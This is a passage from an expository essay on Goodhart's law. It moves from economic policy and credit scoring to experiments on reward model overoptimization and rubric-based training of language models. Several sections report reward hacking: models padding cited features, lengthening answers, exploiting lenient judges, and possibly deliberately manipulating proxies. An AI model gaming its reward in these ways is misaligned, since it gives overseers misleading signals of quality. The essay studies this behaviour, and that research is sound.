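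The early finding of "virtually no evidence" came partly from weak tests, and the later results show that a large change of policy can break a relation, but not that it always will. The output equation changed so little that the change was hard to detect even with 150 quarters of data on each side, and a moderate change of policy affected the inflation equation much less than a large one. However, these studies cover central banks' ordinary adjustments of interest rates, in which nobody was trying to exploit a statistical relation as fully as possible. Rudebusch warns that a model that survived past changes may not be suitable for evaluating policies outside that experience.

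### Applicants who know the scoring rule

Lucas wrote about whole economies, but the same problem arises when a lender or an insurer uses a formula to predict how individuals will behave. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, study a statistician who fits a formula to past data that no one has manipulated and then publishes the formula. Future applicants can change the traits it measures, at a cost the statistician knows. Each applicant maximizes their score minus this cost.

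Suppose a credit score gives a weight of 2 to one trait and 1 to another, and that changing either trait by an amount *a* costs the applicant 2.5*a*². Applicants will then raise the first trait by 0.4 and the second by 0.2. Their scores rise by 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1, although they are no more likely to repay. With costs of this form, this error is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a formula with smaller weights produces less of it.

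The statistician can correct the error by subtracting 1 from every score, which makes the predictions as good as they were on the honest data. But each applicant still loses 0.5 by manipulating their traits and gains nothing from it. An applicant who stopped would save 0.5 but lose a full point, because the formula assumes that everyone manipulates.

The fix depends on manipulation taking the same effort for every applicant. If it takes twice as much effort for half of them, their scores rise by only 0.5. Subtracting the average rise of 0.75 from every score then leaves theirs 0.25 too low and the rest 0.25 too high.

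Hennessy and Goodhart also consider costs that depend on the percentage by which an applicant changes a trait. The statistician then has to change the weights, but they note that the equation for the corrected weight may have no solution. For example, suppose that past data justify deducting 2 points for each missed payment, and that hiding a share *s* of one's missed payments costs 2.5*s*² per payment actually missed. If the lender deducts *b* points per recorded missed payment, applicants hide a share *b*/5 of them. The average deduction per payment actually missed is then *b*(1 − *b*/5), which is at most 1.25, so no value of *b* brings it to 2.

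| Deduction per recorded payment | Share hidden | Deduction per payment actually missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.80 |

No deduction achieves the 2 points indicated by the past data. Once the deduction exceeds 2.5, raising it further reduces the penalty that applicants suffer for a missed payment. To reach 2 points, the lender would have to make missed payments harder to hide, which changes the applicants' situation and not just the formula.

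Cross-validation, a common way to check a formula, tests it on past cases that weren't used to fit it. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this doesn't detect the error. Nobody had a reason to manipulate those cases, since the formula didn't exist yet.

In practice, the lender also has to find out how hard it is for people to manipulate the behaviours it measures. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2018) presents a method that models how hard different behaviours are to change and chooses a rule that should remain accurate even if everyone knows it. A 2025 version of the work reports a large field experiment in Kenya, where the method's linear rules outperformed those from LASSO, a standard method that ignores manipulation. This is some of the best evidence that designers can anticipate how people will respond to a formula.

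### Retraining until nothing changes

Most organizations use a formula until it becomes inaccurate and then fit a new one to recent data, without modeling in advance how people will respond. People respond to the new formula too, so the refitting could go on forever. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) work out the conditions under which it stops in *Performative Prediction*.

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A formula is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces gives the same formula.

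Their main theorem has three ingredients. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the formula. The number γ describes how sharply the prediction loss curves upward around its minimum, and β describes how quickly the slope of the loss can change when either the formula or the data change. If

ε < γ/β,

then repeated retraining converges to a single stable formula. Each round multiplies the distance from that formula by at most εβ/γ. If this is one half, for instance, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. In other words, retraining settles if people's response to a change in the formula is weak enough.

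One of their examples, a biased coin, can also be described as a lender with two equally sized groups of customers. If the lender predicted a 50 per cent chance of repayment for everyone, 70 per cent of the first group and 30 per cent of the second would repay. A higher prediction brings better terms, so raising a group's prediction by 10 percentage points raises its actual repayment rate by 2 points.

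| Round | Prediction for the first group | Actual repayment in the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Limit | 75% | 75% |

The second group moves the same distance in the other direction and ends at 25 per cent. At the stable point, the lender's predictions are correct, so it has no reason to retrain. But the predictions have widened the gap between the groups from 40 to 50 percentage points. Stability means only that the formula is the best fit to the data it produces, and the outcome may still be bad for the customers, or even for the lender.

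It doesn't guarantee the lowest prediction error either. In this example, the lender would do slightly better by predicting about 83 per cent for the first group and 17 per cent for the second. Actual repayment would then be about 77 and 23 per cent, so these predictions would be wrong on average. But they would push customers towards more predictable behaviour, and the average squared error would fall from 0.1875 to 0.1833. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under somewhat different conditions on the loss, the distance between a stable formula and the one with the lowest error is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close if people respond only weakly.

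If people respond strongly, there may be no stable formula. For example, suppose an app predicts whether a road will be congested. If it predicts congestion, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear, but if it predicts a clear road, drivers fill it. Retraining makes the app alternate between the two predictions forever, and each is wrong.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender using data on about 18,000 people who could change three of their ten recorded traits. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly but didn't settle when they responded strongly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. Retraining may still converge in such cases, and better methods can extend the guarantee. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta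 and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

The theory also assumes that the same formula produces the same data whenever an organization uses it. The Phillips curve example violates this assumption, because inflation of 6 per cent gives unemployment of 4 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second. Applicants who gradually discover new ways to raise their scores would violate it too. A formula that was stable last year might then need retraining even though nobody has changed it.

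### A variable that the policy creates

People's response is a missing variable in one sense, because someone who knew how expectations form, or what it costs to hide a missed payment, could have predicted every failure in these examples. But, as with the cobra bounty, the response did not appear in data from before the policy, so searching for whatever explained past errors would not have found it.

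This weakens the missing-variable view more as practical advice than as an explanation. A complete specification has to include what people would do under every rule the designer might choose, including the rule based on that specification. Stable formulas and Hennessy and Goodhart's correction show that this self-reference can have a finite solution instead of leading to an endless regress. Regime change therefore doesn't establish the intrinsic view, but it adds a reason why harder optimization can open new gaps, since larger weights and bigger policy changes give people more reason to respond.

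The harm to the true goal depends on how strongly people respond to the rule, and the studies of monetary policy suggest that the response is sometimes too weak to matter. A designer can rarely know its strength beforehand. Without a reliable theory of how people will behave, the designer can measure their response only by putting a rule into effect, at least on a small scale, and so has to choose the first rule without that measurement.

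## Experiments that turn up the optimization

Researchers who work with language models can repeat the same run at many levels of optimization pressure, keep everything else fixed, and see where performance on the true goal starts to fall. Historical cases don't allow this, since nobody can rerun the British economy of the 1970s with a slightly different monetary target. The main obstacle in the experiments is the cost of measuring performance on the true goal thousands of times.

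### A model in place of people

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early version of the experiment with human labellers. The researchers trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries, then trained a language model to write summaries that scored highly. With further optimization, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with their preferences. The researchers noted that the reward model had limited capacity and had been trained on few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries.

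Gao and colleagues made the experiment practical to repeat by replacing the human judges with a gold reward model. A language model writes pairs of responses to a prompt, and the gold model, which has 6 billion parameters, labels the one it scores higher as better. A smaller network, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learns from up to 90,000 of these labels and becomes the proxy. Gao and colleagues then optimize against the proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and record the gold score at each level of optimization.

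Experimenters usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates reality, where human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

One of Gao and colleagues' prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 selects the right answer, a sponge, but best-of-100 selects an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rises from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score falls from 0.48 to −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve.

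### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues fitted one curve to each method. With *d* again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the average gain in gold score follows

*d*(*a* − *bd*) for best-of-n, and

*d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients depend on the proxy. The first formula, chosen after results up to *n* = 1,000 were known, accurately predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

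For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the formula can be written in terms of the number of samples, *n*. The table shows this for *a* = 1 and two values of *b*, chosen for illustration.

| Samples | *d* | Gain if *b* = 0.2 | Gain if *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
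| 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 5.00 | 0 | 2.50 |

With *b* = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 samples, and the first ten samples provide more than 70 per cent of it. The gain then declines slowly. It is only 7 per cent below its peak at 60,000 samples and reaches zero at about 200 billion. Halving *b* doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak to about 200 billion samples, so a moderate improvement in the proxy can put the peak beyond any practical search.

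Past *d* = *a*/*b*, the formula predicts a score below the starting level. Selecting on a proxy whose error is independent of the goal can't push the score that low, so the prediction could be right only if errors tended to be larger for bad responses. The prediction also extrapolates far beyond the data.

The reinforcement learning curve is more sensitive to its second coefficient, β. It peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>α/β − 1</sup>, where the gain is β*d*. If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak gain is 1.36 at *d* = 2.7. Halving β raises the peak to 5.0 and moves it to *d* = 20. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

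Distances from the two methods aren't comparable. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement, partly because many changes to a policy are unrelated to reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of distance, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had smaller values of *b* and β, so the true score peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly with the number of parameters, with no size at which a proxy suddenly became safe.

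More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, so the proxies evidently lacked information rather than training time.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's errors sooner. Gold scores for both policies peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was capable by current standards.

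A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although this result may depend on the training settings.

### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train the policy directly on people's comparisons. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best known of these, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether these methods avoid overoptimization.

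They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. Each method has a setting that controls how far the model may move from the reference model, and they tried seven values of it. GPT-4 then judged how often the new summaries were better than those in the dataset.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference. Runs with loose limits often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately, while the largest model's fell little or not at all under IPO. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in *d*, the form they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support the rise and fall more clearly than they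 support either formula.

DPO is known to make responses longer, so Rafailov and colleagues also tried a version that corrects for length. The win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the fall worse. The correction removed the advantage of length, the obvious exploitable feature, but left other features to exploit.

They attribute the decline to gaps in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two equal probability. One labeller prefers the first to the second, and another prefers the reverse. Any policy that gives these two responses equal probability then minimizes the DPO loss. Such a policy could give each of them 50 per cent, or give each 1 per cent and the third response 98 per cent, even though nobody has judged the third response. In a small simulation, all three methods moved probability onto sequences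 absent from the training data.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons was a poor warning sign. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately a model ranked pairs of responses and how good its summaries were. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: the effect on training depends on where the proxy disagrees with the gold model as well as how often, and the responses change during training while the test set stays the same.

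### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it with larger models. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion.

They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection covering code, mathematics and other subjects. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which they paired into 300 comparisons for the gold model to label. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They then scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any *n* up to 8,192.

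This peak gain grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For four of the ten settings, the table gives *R*², the share of the variation that each formula accounts for. "Noisy" labels sometimes favour the response with the lower gold score, and about a third of them differ from the noiseless labels. "Tilting" gives high-scoring responses more weight instead of always choosing the highest.

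| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(ln *M*) | ln *M* | √*M* | *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth proportional to *M* or √*M*. They barely distinguish √(ln *M*) from ln *M* for the smallest proxy, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. With noiseless labels and the two larger proxies, √(ln *M*) predicted significantly better than ln *M*.

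Either way, returns diminish quickly. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(ln *M*) by about 40 per cent. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, would raise it by only about 22 per cent. A developer might also see smaller gains than those reported, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to choose the best *n*.

The formula comes from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant. A response that nobody compared is, as far as the data show, average. So the expected gain can't exceed that of the best relevant response among those compared. The KL divergence *K* sets a separate limit, and together they give

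gain ≤ σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)}).

If one response in a hundred is relevant and there are 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations. Reaching that limit requires a *K* of at least 8.7, and optimizing further cannot raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a gain within a constant factor of the limit.

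The proxy in that proof is the expected true reward of each response, given the comparison data. Under the model's assumption that relevance is independent of reward, any policy's average proxy score equals its average true reward. Allowing a larger *K* can only raise the best achievable proxy score or leave it unchanged, so under more optimization pressure the true reward levels off and never falls.

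The proof's proxy works because it gives an average score to every response that nobody compared. A trained network instead scores unfamiliar responses by their resemblance to familiar ones, and some of those scores are far too high. The proof's proxy is a version of the Bayesian reply to noisy measures and, like that reply, depends on knowing the right prior.

### A fall with nothing withheld

In the gold-model experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, the proxy and the gold model receive the same prompt and response. The gold score depends on nothing else, so the proxy is missing no variable. If the gold score still falls, the cause must be something other than a missing input. The natural candidates are limited data and limited capacity, and Gao and colleagues showed that changing either one changes the curve.

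*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which uses simulated annotators, varied the quality of the labels instead. Without added noise, win rates kept rising as the number of samples grew. With 25 per cent of the labels flipped, the win rate eventually fell, and flipping more labels made the fall worse. Here too, the proxy had access to all the information it needed. But a fall doesn't require noise, since Gao and colleagues' labels had none.

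Defenders of the missing-variable view could reply that a network too small to use a feature has in effect omitted it. Gao and colleagues allow for this description and compare the failure to the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describing every proxy as a compressed version of a complex goal. They list limited model capacity among the causes of the compression, along with checks that cover only the final answer.

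This describes the 12-million-parameter proxy fairly well, since it apparently couldn't distinguish a good answer to the riddle from a bad one. But it changes the remedy that follows from the missing-variable view. The designers can't repair such a proxy by adding an attribute to a list, because the text already contains every attribute. They need a larger network or more comparisons, both of which gradually postponed the peak in these experiments.

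The same experiments don't establish the intrinsic view either. The gold model is a finite specification, and an exact copy of it would never fail as a proxy, however strongly it was optimized. The plateau in Aouad and colleagues' proof also shows that limited data alone doesn't make a fall inevitable. The experiments do show that proxies can collapse even when no input is omitted, and that practical improvements may only move the peak. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), for example, repeated retraining reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it.

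### When the proxy can't see something

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) removed information from a reward they could compute exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model states whether a set of rules allows an AI agent's request to use a tool, and cites the features of the request that determine the answer. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the agent's past violations, which gives 124,416 possible cases. A program can check every case, so the experimenters know exactly which features matter.

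The true reward falls if an explanation leaves out relevant features or cites irrelevant ones. One proxy checks only whether the cited features are sufficient to determine the decision, so citing extra features doesn't lower the score. Another rewards citing relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones, and a third checks only whether the stated decision is right. The true reward was 0.731 at the start, and the table shows the results after 150 training steps.

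| Reward used in training | Final proxy score | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact true reward | Same as true reward | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Relevant features only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

Under the first two proxies, the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case it cited eight features when only three mattered. The proxy that checked only the decision failed because it soon gave every answer full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

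The missing-variable view predicts this pattern. The first two proxies did not account for irrelevant citations, and the model exploited the omission, whereas training on the complete reward improved the explanations. But omissions weren't always harmful. A proxy that couldn't distinguish certain similar features ended at 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 for the exact reward. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a model exploits a proxy that over-rewards something the model can do.

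Ten repetitions of the sufficiency experiment used other models and settings. The proxy led to a worse result than the exact reward in all ten, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The size of the damage varied, and five attempts to explain the variation failed.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a larger loss from a cruder omission. It trained a legal-reasoning model on a proxy that ignored whether the answers were correct. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The model's answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training.

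### Human ratings and checkable answers

Two studies from October 2026 test proxies against something other than a gold model. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used datasets in which several people rated the same summaries, translations or stories. In many of the tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the others' ratings as the true goal. The researchers gradually gave more weight to items with high proxy scores instead of generating new text.

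They prove that, when optimization is weak, the gain in human ratings is approximately *Ad* + *Bd*². When *B* is negative, this curve has the same shape as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. *A* depends on how strongly the proxy and the goal vary together, and *B* on how that relationship changes as high-scoring items get more weight. They estimated both from 30 per cent of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. Including *B* reduced the prediction error by about a third for human-rated summaries but made little difference for stories.

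This is weak support for the hump. Almost any smooth curve looks like a quadratic close to its starting point, and Choi and colleagues tested their predictions only at KL divergences up to 0.10, or in some cases 0.20. For comparison, best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19. They state that a negative *B* means the gain is starting to level off, not that it will eventually fall.

Gui and colleagues applied more pressure with best-of-32 tests and found only a few failures, all on a set of Python programming problems. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell with only one reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. It peaked at two samples and had fallen by about 6 percentage points by 32 samples. Three other reward models lowered accuracy as soon as they had more than one program to choose from. The worst lowered it by 17 percentage points, and a model with 340 billion parameters lowered it by nearly 8, so size alone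 didn't prevent the failure.

Only one of the 65 combinations of task and reward model showed a clear hump, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the gold-model experiments, because 32 samples correspond to a distance of only about 1.6. In the worked example with *b* = 0.2, the gain is still rising at that distance and doesn't peak until about 1,400 samples. Most of these reward models might also peak later, or not at all. The three that did harm from the start are harder to fit to Gao and colleagues' formula, which allows an immediate decline only if *a* is zero or negative.

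### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model is a stand-in for what people want. In the riddle example, best-of-30,000 selects an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scores at 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. A person would probably call this a failure, but its gold score counts as a recovery in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design misses any difference between the labels and what people intend, for example when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they want.

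Because the gold score depends only on text that the proxy can read, these experiments exclude failures caused by information outside the text, such as whether a program is secure once people use it. They can show that proxies fail even when no input is missing, but not how often real proxies fail because one is. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model also has only twice as many parameters as the largest proxy, which is a smaller gap than the one between a network and human values.

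The optimization pressure was modest too. Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n search corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10, and Aouad and colleagues' to about 8. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further, but Gao, Rafailov, Aouad, Arunkumar and their colleagues optimized policies with at most about 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues thought more capable systems might deliberately manipulate a proxy, in which case the paper's curves might no longer apply.

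## Experiments that repair the proxy

Researchers have often found what a proxy lacks and added it, but they have seldom then optimized the new proxy harder than the old one. Many of their results therefore show only the early improvement that both explanations predict.

### Nine flawed reward functions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote both the true rewards and the proxies, so they knew exactly what each proxy got wrong. They built nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right attributes the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with another, such as commuting time with average speed. One measured the right kind of thing in too few places. Pan and colleagues then trained networks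 of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

| Fault in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Different quantity | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the traffic task, small networks that maximized average speed slowed the other cars slightly to let a car join the highway. Networks above a certain size blocked the ramp instead, which Laidlaw and colleagues use as an example of reward hacking. An engineer who had tested only the small networks would have seen no need to repair the proxy.

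One pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of restrictions. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before any visible signs of infection, which was good for hospitals and the economy but would have been unpopular. The missing-variable view predicts this kind of failure. Wrong weights did less harm, but there are too few cases to generalize from. Three weighting errors looked harmless when Pan and colleagues enlarged the agent, but one of them, in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when they trained the agent for longer instead.

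They proposed looking for policies that behave differently from a trusted one, because a sudden fall comes with little warning. They didn't retrain the agents on corrected proxies.

### Answer length

Reward models often favour long answers, and researchers have tried to correct this in several ways. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) first measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length. They grouped answers from before and after training by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens (words or parts of words), and measured how much the reward rose within each group, where length can explain little of the rise.

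The rise within groups accounted for 2 per cent of the total gain on general questions, 27 per cent in dialogue and 53 per cent on technical questions. The rest came from writing longer answers. The figure for technical questions may be high because those answers were close to the length limit before training.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. In dialogue, simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for ordinary RLHF. The judges' own preference for length may explain part of this result, but not all of it. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the original model, the answers were even longer but won only 52 per cent of the time.

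Correcting the reward was harder than finding the fault. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on both kinds of question. In dialogue, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the new answers to those from ordinary RLHF only 44 per cent of the time.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the training comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. On general questions, this reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the model had apparently learned little besides length. Data augmentation worked better, halving the correlation without reducing accuracy.

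Later methods, such as ODIN (2024), separate length from the rest of the reward. But controlling length doesn't necessarily prevent quality from falling. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, the win rate still rose and then fell after a correction for length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for medical advice. Its models were trained on rubrics, checklists that another language model applies to each answer. After 300 training steps, answers were four times as long as before. Their appropriateness, scored on criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training, had fallen from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the maximum length made the answers 42 per cent shorter, but appropriateness was still only 27.1.

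### Repairing a proxy for legal style

The proxy in *Better Call Reward* rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. Over 476 training steps, the average proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

The true reward barely changed even though accuracy collapsed, because wrong answers became rarer along with right ones. The reward is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, the model got 50 per cent of the test questions right and 40 per cent wrong, for an average reward of 0.10. After training, it got 7.2 per cent right and 3.7 per cent wrong, for an average of about 0.04.

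The answers may be missing because the software cut off every response at 256 tokens, not because the model learned to avoid answering. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the proxy rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, so responses grew until they reached the limit, probably before the model could write its answer. *Better Call Reward* notes that repeating the test with a higher limit would settle the question.

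The paper proposes several repairs but doesn't test them. One is to add a reward for correctness. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, compared with about 1.0 for the long responses in the second half of training. The paper estimates that correctness would need a weight of more than about 2 for a short correct answer to match the long responses, but this assumes that the answer is certain to be right. The original model was right on 55.6 per cent of the questions it answered, so each answer would gain only 0.11 times the weight on average, and the weight would have to be about 19. A simpler repair is to ask for the answer first, which adds nothing to the proxy.

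Another possible repair is to reward only plausible citations. The researchers wrote a program that checked the form of each citation, and it accepted all 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's answers. At least one looked like a garbled version of a real case. Adding this check to the proxy would therefore have changed little. The researchers recommend looking up each citation in a database of cases.

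### Adding criteria to a rubric

Designers can add a missing variable to a rubric by writing one more sentence. The reward is usually the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that an answer meets, as judged by a model.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repaired rubrics by comparing strong answers. The language model GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. It then identified what distinguished two strong answers and revised the rubric to reflect the difference. In one example, two excellent answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent imaging. In a version that repeated this process, each round began with the two answers that scored highest on the latest rubric.

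The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of a stronger version of the same model. The last column shows how often the rubric and GPT-4.1's direct judgement agreed on pairs of strong answers, with ties counted as disagreements.

| Rubric | Health win rate | Finance win rate | Agreement on strong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 21.7% | 37.2% | 40.3% |
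| Revised using one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% | 42.2% |
| Revised using one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| Revised using four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Revised using four excellent, more varied pairs | 34.4% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

Zhang and colleagues then trained for longer. With the original rubrics, or rubrics revised only once, performance peaked early and fell quickly. With the rubrics from the last row, it stayed high for much longer but eventually fell too, as the intrinsic view predicts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the final answers, so different preferences between writer and judge don't explain the decline. But the rubrics may have lacked criteria that would have prevented it.

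The experiment doesn't show whether longer rubrics help, because GPT-4.1 changed more than the number of criteria. It also split criteria, made vague ones more specific and removed redundant ones.

Zhang and colleagues chose strong answers because they argue that errors in scoring the best answers cause most of the harm. In their mathematical model, true quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and optimization gives more weight to answers with high proxy scores. If the proxy ranks the best 10% of answers in reverse order and the rest correctly, average quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.925 as optimization increases, then falls only to 0.90. But if the proxy instead swaps the scores of the best 1% and the worst 1%, strong optimization drives quality almost to zero. The greater danger comes from bad answers with high proxy scores, which are unlikely to be found by comparing excellent answers.

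*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for bad answers that meet every criterion in a rubric. One language model writes such an answer, and another confirms that it has a serious defect. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only for "Paris" and so give full marks to an answer that says Paris is in Asia. A third model then revises the rubric, and the revision stands only if the bad answer loses credit and a reviewing model approves. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no revision.

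The revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, up from 70.1 per cent. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement probably came from better criteria rather than longer lists. When the first model described possible defects instead of writing a bad answer, accuracy was only 71.7 per cent.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three language models on 2,000 prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For one of the models, rubrics built by the *Chasing the Tail* method gave a slightly higher raw win rate (40.0 per cent against 39.6) but a lower one after correcting for length (31.9 against 33.6). These results were measured only at the end of training, so they can't be used to tell whether the repair moved the peak or removed it.

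The search found fewer gaps after a few rounds, but the rubric may still have been incomplete, because a policy in training might find bad answers that the attacking model would never write. Wang and colleagues warn more generally that policies and evaluators can adapt to each other and keep their shared blind spots.

*RARE* (2026) made a more controlled comparison, using script writing. At three points during training, the researchers made two copies of the model and trained one on the original rubric and the other on a rubric they had revised using the latest outputs. The revised rubric produced better scripts each time, but the comparison lasted only 20 more steps, too few to tell whether performance would later have peaked again. *RARE* also gives a reason for revising rubrics during training. As the model changed, a growing share of the original criteria gave full marks to all eight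 answers in a batch and so stopped distinguishing between them.

### A better judge for the same rubric

A rubric can include the right criteria and still fail because the judge applies them badly. For example, *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges may give high marks for empty assurances or generic safety advice even when the required content is missing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rubrics the same and changed the judge. In medicine, the weaker judge agreed with the majority of a panel of three strong models on 83 per cent of criteria, and the stronger judge on 92 per cent. They measured performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by doctors. With the weaker judge, the score peaked at 0.293 after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge,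 the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

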